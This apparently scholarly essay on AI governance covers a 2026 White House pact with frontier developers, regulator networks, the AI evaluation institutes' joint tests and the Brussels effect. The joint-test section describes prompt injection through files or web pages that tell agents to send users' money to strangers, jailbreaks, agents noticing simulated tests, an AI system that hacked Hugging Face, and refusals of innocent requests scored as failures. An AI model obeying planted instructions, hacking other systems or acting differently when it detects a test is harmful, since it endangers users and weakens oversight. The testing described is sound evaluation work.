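On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed such a pact, a voluntary agreement on frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly the same document, because both accounts, published on 30 September, list the same six companies and the same controls, and both report that the president described the result as morally binding. The second name reflects an executive order of the same day which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super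 intelligence".

The companies agreed to four layers of control but at first set no dates. On 3 December they agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the Reuters report of the meeting, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines.

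| Layer | What the companies agreed in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
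| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from the other layers and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the pact more precise but not binding. An outsider can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

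The auditors also have no common standard to apply. The companies themselves will adopt the "minimum internal standards" due in January, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if its standards were very low. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which auditors could eventually apply.

Supporters present the pact as a better choice than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The president told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and the title of a Scripps News article (2026) sums up his approach: *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.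 According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the speed of technological change, saying it had made the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report obsolete.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives more qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the document as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and calls it "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

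Johnson's argument about the pace of change works better for some parts of the pact than for others. A list of specific tests would quickly go out of date, but a duty to have an outside auditor, or a board committee that reads the auditor's report, does not depend on how current models work. The pace of change is therefore a weak reason to make the audit itself optional. Congress could require all four layers by law and let a regulator update the details, much as the treaty proposals do with computation limits.

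Critics first object that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Duball noticed that the president's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' deceptive practices. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His point about the race is the most serious objection to the pact, because a company that delays a release to fix a problem its auditor found loses ground to a competitor that does not, and the pact does nothing to compensate it.

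On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before its technology hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Company emails showed that executives had wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An internal team of the kind the pact requires would help only if executives listened to it. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to address that weakness, so the terms on which companies hire auditors matter more than when they hire them.

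The companies are still subject to the law under the pact. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned in its share-offering prospectus that it might face unpredictable legal claims. If a signatory ignores an auditor's warning and someone is hurt, a plaintiff could use the pact as evidence of the care a responsible developer should have taken, as the patient did with the hospital standards in *Darling*.

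### Enforcement and limits in the Paris Call

CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call on both enforcement and shared limits, but fixing one problem would not fix the other. Even if the signatories had given an international inspectorate the power to fine them, it would have had very little to enforce, because most of the clauses leave the companies to decide what is appropriate. The signatories could also have written a precise limit into the text without making it binding.

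The loss-avoidance argument may answer the complaint about enforcement, but it does not justify the absence of limits. CeSIA has consistently wanted both limits and enforcement. In 2025 it helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits for AI, with robust enforcement.

It is unclear whether the Paris Call got in the way of such an agreement. No treaty on red lines was close to completion in November 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also joined the more demanding Call for Control, so on this evidence they do not seem to have used a weak text to avoid a strong one. France and Japan signed only the weaker text, so their motives are less clear.

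### What would show that a voluntary scheme displaced a law

To show that the White House pact displaced a law, a critic would need to identify a bill that could have passed and give some reason to think the pact stopped it. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, but that could mean either that it prevented legislation or that it filled a gap legislation was not going to fill.

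Events in the weeks before the signing favour the latter reading. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of a law before the November elections had essentially gone. On the morning of 29 September, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

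Events after the signing do not clearly show that the pact displaced legislation either. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two days after the signing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill. The objection would be evidence of displacement if the objector cited the pact, but not if it rested on grounds that Republicans already held in August.

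This makes it unlikely that the pact stopped a bill that was about to pass, but the negotiations could have had an effect before anyone signed it. If senators knew the White House was negotiating with the companies, some may have held back to see the result. Testimony from senators or their staff, or lobbying records showing that the companies offered the pact as a substitute for a bill, would support that explanation.

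Economists have found signs of this kind of anticipation in other industries. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is not worth their critics' while. The paper tests this idea on toxic chemical emissions in American states and finds that emissions fell more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. So a voluntary scheme can displace a law and still reduce harm. In the model, everyone can even end up better off, because nobody has to pay for the political fight. This depends on companies actually restraining themselves, which outsiders could measure for chemical emissions but cannot yet measure well for AI safety.

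Voluntary norms can also displace law by delaying it. In 1998 European car makers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission accepted the promise in place of legislation. By 2007 it was clear that they would miss the target, and the EU adopted binding limits in 2009. The voluntary scheme probably delayed those limits by about a decade. But the promise set a numerical target, and the Commission had said that it would legislate if the industry missed it, so the failure led to a law. The White House pact has no comparable target. Its signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but did not say what would trigger that.

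The next Congress will offer a better test, because any new bill will have to compete with a pact already in operation. The claim that the pact displaces legislation would be more believable if lawmakers who had supported mandatory audits changed their minds and gave the pact as their reason, if the companies cited it in lobbying against a bill with the same four layers, or if supporters of overriding state AI laws used it to argue that the states had nothing left to do. The president's position complicates any such test, because he opposed legislation before the pact as well as after it, and a bill he vetoed would need two-thirds of both houses to become law, with or without the pact.

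## The view that networks of regulators bring rules together

Countries sometimes adopt similar laws even when no treaty requires it. Some scholars attribute much of this similarity to networks of regulators. Securities regulators, competition authorities and food safety agencies deal directly with their counterparts abroad, usually without going through foreign ministries. Their agreements are rarely binding, but the officials then write or enforce binding rules at home, and those rules become more alike.

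Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, gave the best-known account of this view in the book *A New World Order* (2004). Slaughter argues that a state's regulators, judges and legislators each build their own foreign ties, so the state does not deal with the world as a single unit. Some networks mainly exchange information, some help their members enforce national laws across borders, and some exist to harmonise rules. In *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* (2004), Slaughter argues that even the networks that only share information make national laws more alike. Slaughter hoped that networks could eventually create "a genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions". Slaughter later recalled in strategy+business, a management magazine, having gone further in 1996 by presenting networks as "a kind of panacea" that would make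 the United Nations and the World Trade Organization much less important.

In his 2002 article *The Architecture of International Cooperation*, Kal Raustiala makes the more modest prediction that networks will supplement treaties, not replace them. Governments find it easier to negotiate a treaty when their agencies have already brought their rules closer together, and agencies with trained staff are better at carrying one out. This version of the networks view fits well with the idea that voluntary norms come first, except that the first step is shared practice among agencies rather than a declaration by presidents.

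### How a network changes national rules

The simplest way networks bring rules together is by sharing information. An agency drafting a rule on a new subject wants to know what others have tried, and a network can survey its members and turn their answers into a code of best practice. Slaughter argues that the code gains authority as the survey covers more countries. Copying it also saves a small agency a lot of work. However, the code reflects only what members chose to report, and the largest agencies usually have the most to report.

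When agencies measure a risk in the same way, they can compare results, so a government can no longer defend an unusual rule by pointing to its own unusual data. But countries that share a method can still choose different rules. For example, two countries can measure drivers' blood alcohol in the same way and set different limits.

Under peer review, members examine one another. Since 2002, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the network of stock market regulators, has had an agreement on sharing evidence in cross-border investigations. A regulator that wants to sign must show that its national law lets it obtain and hand over records such as bank and trading data, and other members check the application. Some countries had to change their laws to qualify.

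Training mostly spreads rules in one direction, from strong agencies to weak ones, which Raustiala calls regulatory export. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has run courses for foreign regulators since the early 1990s, and an official who learns from American instructors how to investigate fraud may well go home with American ideas about what a securities law should contain.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts tests or approvals done in another, as OECD members do with safety tests on chemicals. Companies then have a financial reason to support the common method, because they pay for one test instead of several. Mutual recognition also requires the most trust, since a country that accepts foreign tests relies on the weakest agency in the group, so members usually agree on methods and inspect one another first.

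These mechanisms do not explain why officials go along with the network. They may care about their standing among peers, or weaker agencies may be following stronger ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the countries with the most respected agencies also have the largest markets.

### A test on insider-trading laws

Insider trading means buying or selling shares on the basis of confidential information. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, used data on 116 countries between 1977 and 2006 to test whether networks help explain the spread of rules against it. They looked separately at two kinds of connection, direct ties to powerful regulators and membership of IOSCO, and at two outcomes, adopting the rules and later enforcing them.

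Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt insider-trading rules, while IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules after adopting them. The enforcement result matters because many countries had laws they never used. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned the practice, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. A country can easily pass a law to please a powerful partner, but enforcing it takes investigators who know what to look for and foreign colleagues who answer their requests. A network can help supply both.

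The study cannot rule out that something else led countries both to form these connections and to regulate insider trading. For example, a government that already planned to clean up its stock market had good reason to join IOSCO. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* attributes the adoption and enforcement of these laws to competition for foreign investment, combined with electoral rules that make some governments more responsive to that competition. Both explanations could be partly right, since a country competing for investment would want the training and contacts that IOSCO offers.

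### When members gain and lose unequally

Pierre-Hugues Verdier made the main objection in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). Regulators answer to their own governments and legislatures and are lobbied by domestic industries, so they bring national interests into the network. This does little harm when members mainly need a common rule, as with traffic lights. It matters when each possible rule favours some members over others, or when a member can gain by agreeing to a rule and then ignoring it. Treaty negotiators can address these problems by offering a concession on another subject or setting up a court, but a securities commissioner cannot offer lower tariffs in exchange for a stricter accounting rule. Verdier therefore expects networks to do well on easy subjects and struggle on hard ones. His examples include the Basel Committee of bank supervisors.

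The objection applies easily to AI. Suppose ten governments' testing institutes proposed that no company release a frontier model until one of the institutes had tested it for two months. The United States would bear much of the cost, as it would with most strict AI rules. The other institutes could offer it nothing in return, and the head of the American institute would have no authority to accept the deal anyway.

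Defenders can reply that networks seldom have to settle such conflicts alone. In *Governing International Securities Markets*, Kempthorne traces how IOSCO created and strengthened four standards between 1991 and 2010, on cross-border financial crime, the general principles of securities regulation, credit rating agencies and hedge funds. He attributes them to the network of regulators, to domestic legislatures and to states, whose influence varied. A network can thus work out the technical content of a rule while others supply the political force. The enforcement result for IOSCO members also suggests that a network adds something even where power explains why countries adopted the rule. This is a good defence of Raustiala's version, but defenders who use it give up Slaughter's early hope that networks would make formal institutions unnecessary, because they concede that someone outside the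 network must settle the most contentious questions.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Government institutes that test AI models formed a network of this kind in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Slaughter's *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy* distinguishes networks that work inside an international organisation from those that operate under an agreement between governments. The AI network is closer to the second kind because it built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024.

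The members describe themselves as "technical organisations" and list four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They "plan" work in each area, and each paragraph includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On Abbott and Snidal's scales of obligation, precision and delegation, the statement clearly rates [–,–,–], the lowest level on all three.

The American hosts wanted convergence from the start. According to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, one aim was to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The United States was the network's first chair. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from USAID, the US aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following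 year. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but these criteria are so general that any developer would probably claim to meet them.

Before the network met, Fort considered in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) which countries' institutes should write safety standards together. Fort compared three groups on how quickly they could respond to change, how legitimate others would find their standards, and how much expertise they had.

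| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, like the existing AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

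Fort recommended using all three for different standards. The network that emerged has nearly the same members as the Seoul group, but it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. By Fort's reasoning, it should be quick and expert but have trouble persuading outsiders. Its members have no counterpart forum that includes China. The inclusive committee has existed for years, but it works slowly, typically revises its standards every five years and puts most of them behind a paywall.

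### What the joint tests found

The network's most substantial work has been a series of joint tests, in which institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered academic knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. NIST reported at the founding meeting that small differences in method could change the results. This complicates efforts to get countries to accept each other's tests, because two institutes that agree on acceptable risk could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

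Singapore led the second test, on whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Human graders sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, and the AI model that graded the answers still needed human checking, especially on subtle harms.

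The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It had two strands, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent requests involving a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle badly.

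The agents did poorly, with the larger model passing 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Neither got above 57 percent in any language. Some categories in the earlier chat test had reached about 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different. Refusing an innocent request also counted as a fail, so not every fail meant harm. Two other models acted as judges, and their grades differed from the human graders' on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The model judges were usually too lenient. For example, some of them passed agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human graders failed.

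Good scores were sometimes misleading too. The smaller model scored better in Farsi than in English on the information-leak tasks, but the Canadian team suspected this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions written in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The Canadian and French teams also reported different English pass rates for the same larger model, 57 and 60 percent, a difference of four or five tasks.

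Britain led the other strand, which tested the hacking skills of two openly released models on standard security exercises. The test machines had faults in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. An agency that relied on such a score could clear a dangerous model for release.

The published results are most useful as evidence about testing, which was the institutes' stated purpose. The fraud tasks ran once per language with simulated tools, and some agents noticed the simulation. The network's tests are also separate from the work that individual institutes do with developers. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes partnerships with the American and British institutes and mentions the network as a place for shared priorities and methods.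 Members also run smaller joint projects. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) mentions one in which Singapore and South Korea tested agents for data leaks.

### A new name and the first guidance

The American institute is not named among the participants in the second and third tests, although the first was partly its project. It remained in the network, and the Australian government (2025) listed the United States among the nine members at a July 2025 meeting that only Kenya missed. But in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and announced that Britain would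 coordinate the network's work.

By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute, so the network's new name followed changes its members had already made at home. Verdier would predict this, since agencies cannot keep safety as a shared purpose for long if their governments stop using the word. But the technical work continued through a change of American president and a change of name, which fits Slaughter's account.

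In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agreed and five on which they did not. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them, as does NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it and report enough detail for others to repeat it. They had not settled how flexible a reporting template should be. Nine months later the signatories of the Paris Call promised to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, which has yet to be designed.

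The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued their first full guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, to define exactly what they are measuring, choose a benchmark that measures it, get the model to perform as well as the purpose of the test requires, and check automated grading against human judgement. It draws heavily on a NIST draft, and a footnote cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator in Nairobi or Tokyo who follows the guidance will learn some American methods and what European rules expect. This is a small example of Slaughter's information network.

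The guidance leaves out much of what a safety auditor would need. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord will have to assess, among other things, controls meant to keep models behaving as intended and out of other people's systems, and the guidance would not help them assess either kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

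### Three powers the network lacks

IOSCO is influential partly because it has members that write or enforce their own countries' rules. Most of the AI institutes do neither. The clearest exception is the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act and can use the network's methods directly when it supervises companies. It was also one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Elsewhere, an institute has to persuade a ministry or legislature to act. The network's guidance can still be useful because, as Fort points out, a law can refer to a voluntary standard. But the network cannot decide when, or whether, its work becomes law.

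The network's founding statement also does not provide for any review of whether members keep their commitments. An institute that stops sharing results "as appropriate" has broken no commitment, and no other member is responsible for asking why. The joint tests include an early form of peer review. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks in the agent test, and Australia and Japan reran parts of the language test. But they were checking measurements, not whether governments do what they promised at summits. IOSCO's screening of applicants is useful because IOSCO checks whether a country's law allows its regulator to do what it has promised. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether each institute can obtain a model from a developer that refuses to hand it over.

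The network also has no way to penalize outsiders. The Financial Action Task Force, a network against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Countries and companies that ignore the AI institutes face no comparable penalty. Mutual recognition of evaluations could create a milder incentive, because a developer tested by one institute could avoid repeating the test in nine other places. But this would be an advantage only where testing is compulsory, and the members would first have to solve the problems that the joint tests revealed.

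Some scholars would not want the network to acquire such powers. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that many overlapping forums can adapt to AI faster than a central body and can carry on when one of them fails. They compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body, but admit that engineers had to add security and privacy to it later. The comparison leaves out that the internet's voluntary standards work so well partly because a computer that does not follow the shared protocols cannot connect, so no one has to enforce them. By contrast, a developer that ignores the institutes' guidance can still release its model.

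## The view that large markets and great powers decide

An AI safety institute usually has no power to keep a model off the market, but a government can forbid companies to sell one in its territory. If the territory has enough customers, companies may change the product to keep selling there, and some will then sell the changed product everywhere. Several scholars think that this power does more to align national rules than declarations or networks of officials do. They disagree about whether one large market is enough or the largest powers have to agree first.

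### Strict rules that spread through trade

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described cases in which trade made rules stricter, and called this the California effect. Many critics of globalisation had expected countries to loosen their rules as they competed for investment. American scholars call that the Delaware effect, after the state whose management-friendly company law attracts corporations from other states. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, explain that the California effect begins when a company has to meet a rich market's strict standards in order to export there. Once it has paid to do so, it gains if its own government adopts the same standards, because it can make one product for both markets and competitors that sell only at home must then pay to comply too. Such companies may lobby alongside environmentalists, in what scholars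 call a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, because preachers and illegal sellers both gained from bans on alcohol.

The effect is strongest for rules about the product itself, such as limits on car exhaust, and weaker for rules about how factories make things. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf pointed out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with expensive emission controls, so foreign customers give the mill no reason to clean up.

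The cost of changing also matters. Sebastian Princen compared two European trade bans, one on fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps and one on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones. The fur ban led Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to strengthen their policies. American farmers lost an export market because of the beef ban, but the United States kept its rules because meeting the European ones would have cost much more.

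The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules can spread worldwide. The first is market power, meaning the jurisdiction has customers that exporters cannot afford to lose. An EU law on scrapped cars influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. The third is a preference for strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too.

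The fourth condition is that the rule applies to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers will not leave Europe because the EU tightens its rules on cosmetics, but banks can move their trading to another city if the EU taxes it. These four conditions let the EU decide what companies sell in Europe. For the rule to spread further, companies must also find it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, although both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared it, because companies cannot merge in one place and stay separate in another. Employers can easily pay different wages in different places, so a European minimum wage gives them no reason to pay the same wage elsewhere.

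Bradford distinguishes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad, from a de jure one, in which foreign governments adopt them. The de facto effect is common and often leaves foreign law unchanged. It can therefore make companies behave more alike without making any norm binding outside Europe. An American who benefits from a European safety rule in this way usually has no legal right to the benefit, and the company can withdraw it.

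### What a developer would choose

According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a company facing a strict law in a foreign market decides whether to stay in that market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make two versions.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1,000 million worldwide before compliance costs, and one jurisdiction then passes a strict law. Complying costs $60 million for tests and documents. It also cuts earnings by 8 percent wherever the developer sells the compliant version, perhaps because that version is slower or refuses more requests. Making a second version costs another $20 million or $100 million. With these invented numbers, the developer is left with the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

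| Strict market's share of earnings | One compliant model | Two versions, second costs 20 | Two versions, second costs 100 | Leave the strict market | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 860 | 916 | 836 | 950 | Leave |
| 10% | 860 | 912 | 832 | 900 | Two versions if the second is cheap, otherwise leave |
| 20% | 860 | 904 | 824 | 800 | Two versions if the second is cheap, otherwise one model |
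| 40% | 860 | 888 | 808 | 600 | Two versions if the second is cheap, otherwise one model |

In the row for 20 percent, the developer with two versions earns 800 elsewhere and 184 in the strict market, then subtracts 60 for compliance and, separately, the cost of the second version. Selling one compliant model everywhere would cost it 8 percent of the 800 it earns elsewhere, or 64, so it prefers one model only if a second version costs more than that. At a share of 40 percent, the threshold falls to 48 because the developer earns less elsewhere.

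Market size mostly determines whether a developer stays in a market that regulates it. Whether people elsewhere benefit from the law depends mostly on how much it would cost the developer to make a separate version for that market. If a separate version costs little, the law will protect only customers in that market, even if the market is large.

### When the great powers disagree

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, puts more weight on governments than on production costs. In a 2007 essay for the online forum Cato Unbound, summarising the book *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner argued that agreement among the governments of the largest markets, which Drezner calls a great power concert, is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Those governments were then the United States and the European Union. Smaller states can block a proposal in a body where every state has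 a vote, but the great powers can then pursue the matter outside it. When poorer countries won an exception to drug patent rules at the World Trade Organization, for example, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent protection.

Whether the great powers agree depends on how much it would cost their industries and consumers to change. Domestic groups resist change more when they have invested more in the existing rules and would find it harder to do something else. Drezner sorts the results into four types, depending on whether the great powers agree and whether other countries share their interests.

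| | Other countries' interests are close to those of the great powers | Other countries' interests differ |
|---|---|---|
| The great powers agree | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone adopts the same rules, as with technical protocols for the internet | Club standards: the great powers write rules in a small body and press others to follow, as in finance after the crises of the 1990s |
| The great powers disagree | Rival standards: each great power recruits allies for its own rules, as with genetically modified crops | Sham standards: governments endorse common rules that nobody enforces, as with internet content |

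Bradford disputes the lower half of this scheme, arguing that if the five conditions hold, the strictest regulator prevails even when the great powers disagree, and rival standards do not last. Both scholars cite genetically modified crops. Drezner emphasises that neither the United States nor the EU changed its position, and that the rest of the world split between them. Bradford points out that keeping modified and unmodified crops apart from field to shop is so expensive that some American farmers grow only varieties the EU has approved, wherever they sell them. Both can be right, because Drezner looks mainly at laws and Bradford at what producers do. AI could follow the same pattern, with companies selling a single product under very different American and European laws.

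On Drezner's view, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models cannot lead to effective global rules unless the United States and China join, however many other countries sign. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it contains almost no requirements that could go unenforced, so it doesn't count even as a sham standard. Drezner wrote in a later reply on Cato Unbound that a larger number of great powers would create more forums and choose among them more often. China's proposal for a world AI organisation, alongside the work of the OECD, the G7 and the UN, fits that prediction.

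### Who gains from copying, and who suffers if others do not

Bradford and Drezner say little about why a weaker country might want to copy a stronger one. Beth Simmons, also a political scientist, addressed this in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), a study of financial rules. She starts from a dominant financial centre that has adopted a stricter rule, and asks whether other countries gain by copying it and whether the centre suffers if they do not.

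Vogel and Kagan summarise four cases. Countries that adopt the centre's accounting standards for share offerings attract more foreign capital, so they copy the standards without much pressure. With money laundering rules, a country may profit from accepting dirty money while the centre suffers, so the centre uses international bodies to force the others to follow. With bank capital rules, countries had a reason to copy the centre, and the centre suffered if they didn't. When Simmons wrote, neither was true of information sharing between securities regulators, and national practices stayed far apart.

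That last case changed soon afterwards, when IOSCO developed its agreement on sharing evidence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is consistent with Simmons's argument, because the attacks made governments more worried about what foreign secrecy could hide. But a forecast based on these two questions holds only while the answers to them stay the same.

AI safety looks more like money laundering than accounting. A country with no leading developers may gain little by copying another country's rules for frontier models, and might attract developers by staying lax. But a dangerous model built there could help someone attack computer systems anywhere. Simmons's reasoning therefore suggests that rules would spread more through pressure from the dominant centre than through voluntary imitation. The dominant centre for frontier AI, however, is the United States, which in late 2026 relied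 mainly on voluntary commitments at the federal level. A centre with no strict rules of its own has none to press on other countries, and may press them to relax theirs.

### Duties on training and duties on release

For AI, the cost of a second version depends on how early in development the two versions have to separate. Early separation, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", is expensive because the developer has to repeat work it would normally do once for all its customers. A late fork can cost almost nothing. When Europe revised its driver-assistance rules, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

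A law that bars certain material from a model's training data would probably force a developer that wanted to use the material elsewhere to train two models, and the most capable models are very expensive to train. A law that requires a chatbot to tell users they are talking to a machine affects only the interface. The developer can look up roughly where each user is and show the notice only in the country that requires it. Duties to block certain requests or to keep a model out of certain uses are also easy to confine to one country. On this reasoning, duties on training should spread abroad much more readily than duties on release.

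This seems to contradict Scharpf's point about steel, since a rule on training is a rule about production, but the effect of such a rule depends on what the law makes a condition of sale. A government that regulates only the data centres in its own territory gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, so Bradford's fourth condition is not met. If the government instead requires proof of how a model was trained before anyone can sell access to it, developers cannot avoid the rule by moving their computers. The European fur ban worked this way by making market access depend on how hunters caught the animals.

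Whether a rule covers training or release does not fully determine whether it affects users in other countries. Developers can sometimes change a model's behaviour after the main training run by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning is enough to satisfy a law, a developer can cheaply make a compliant version for that market and keep the original for everyone else. Some release rules are also hard to confine to one country. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot stop people from sharing copies across borders, so one large market's rule about what it may publish could affect users everywhere.

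### The 2022 forecast

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed the year before. They used the term Brussels effect more broadly than Bradford does, to mean any spread of EU rules, whatever its cause. They tentatively concluded that companies would follow parts of the law outside Europe and that some foreign governments would copy parts of it.

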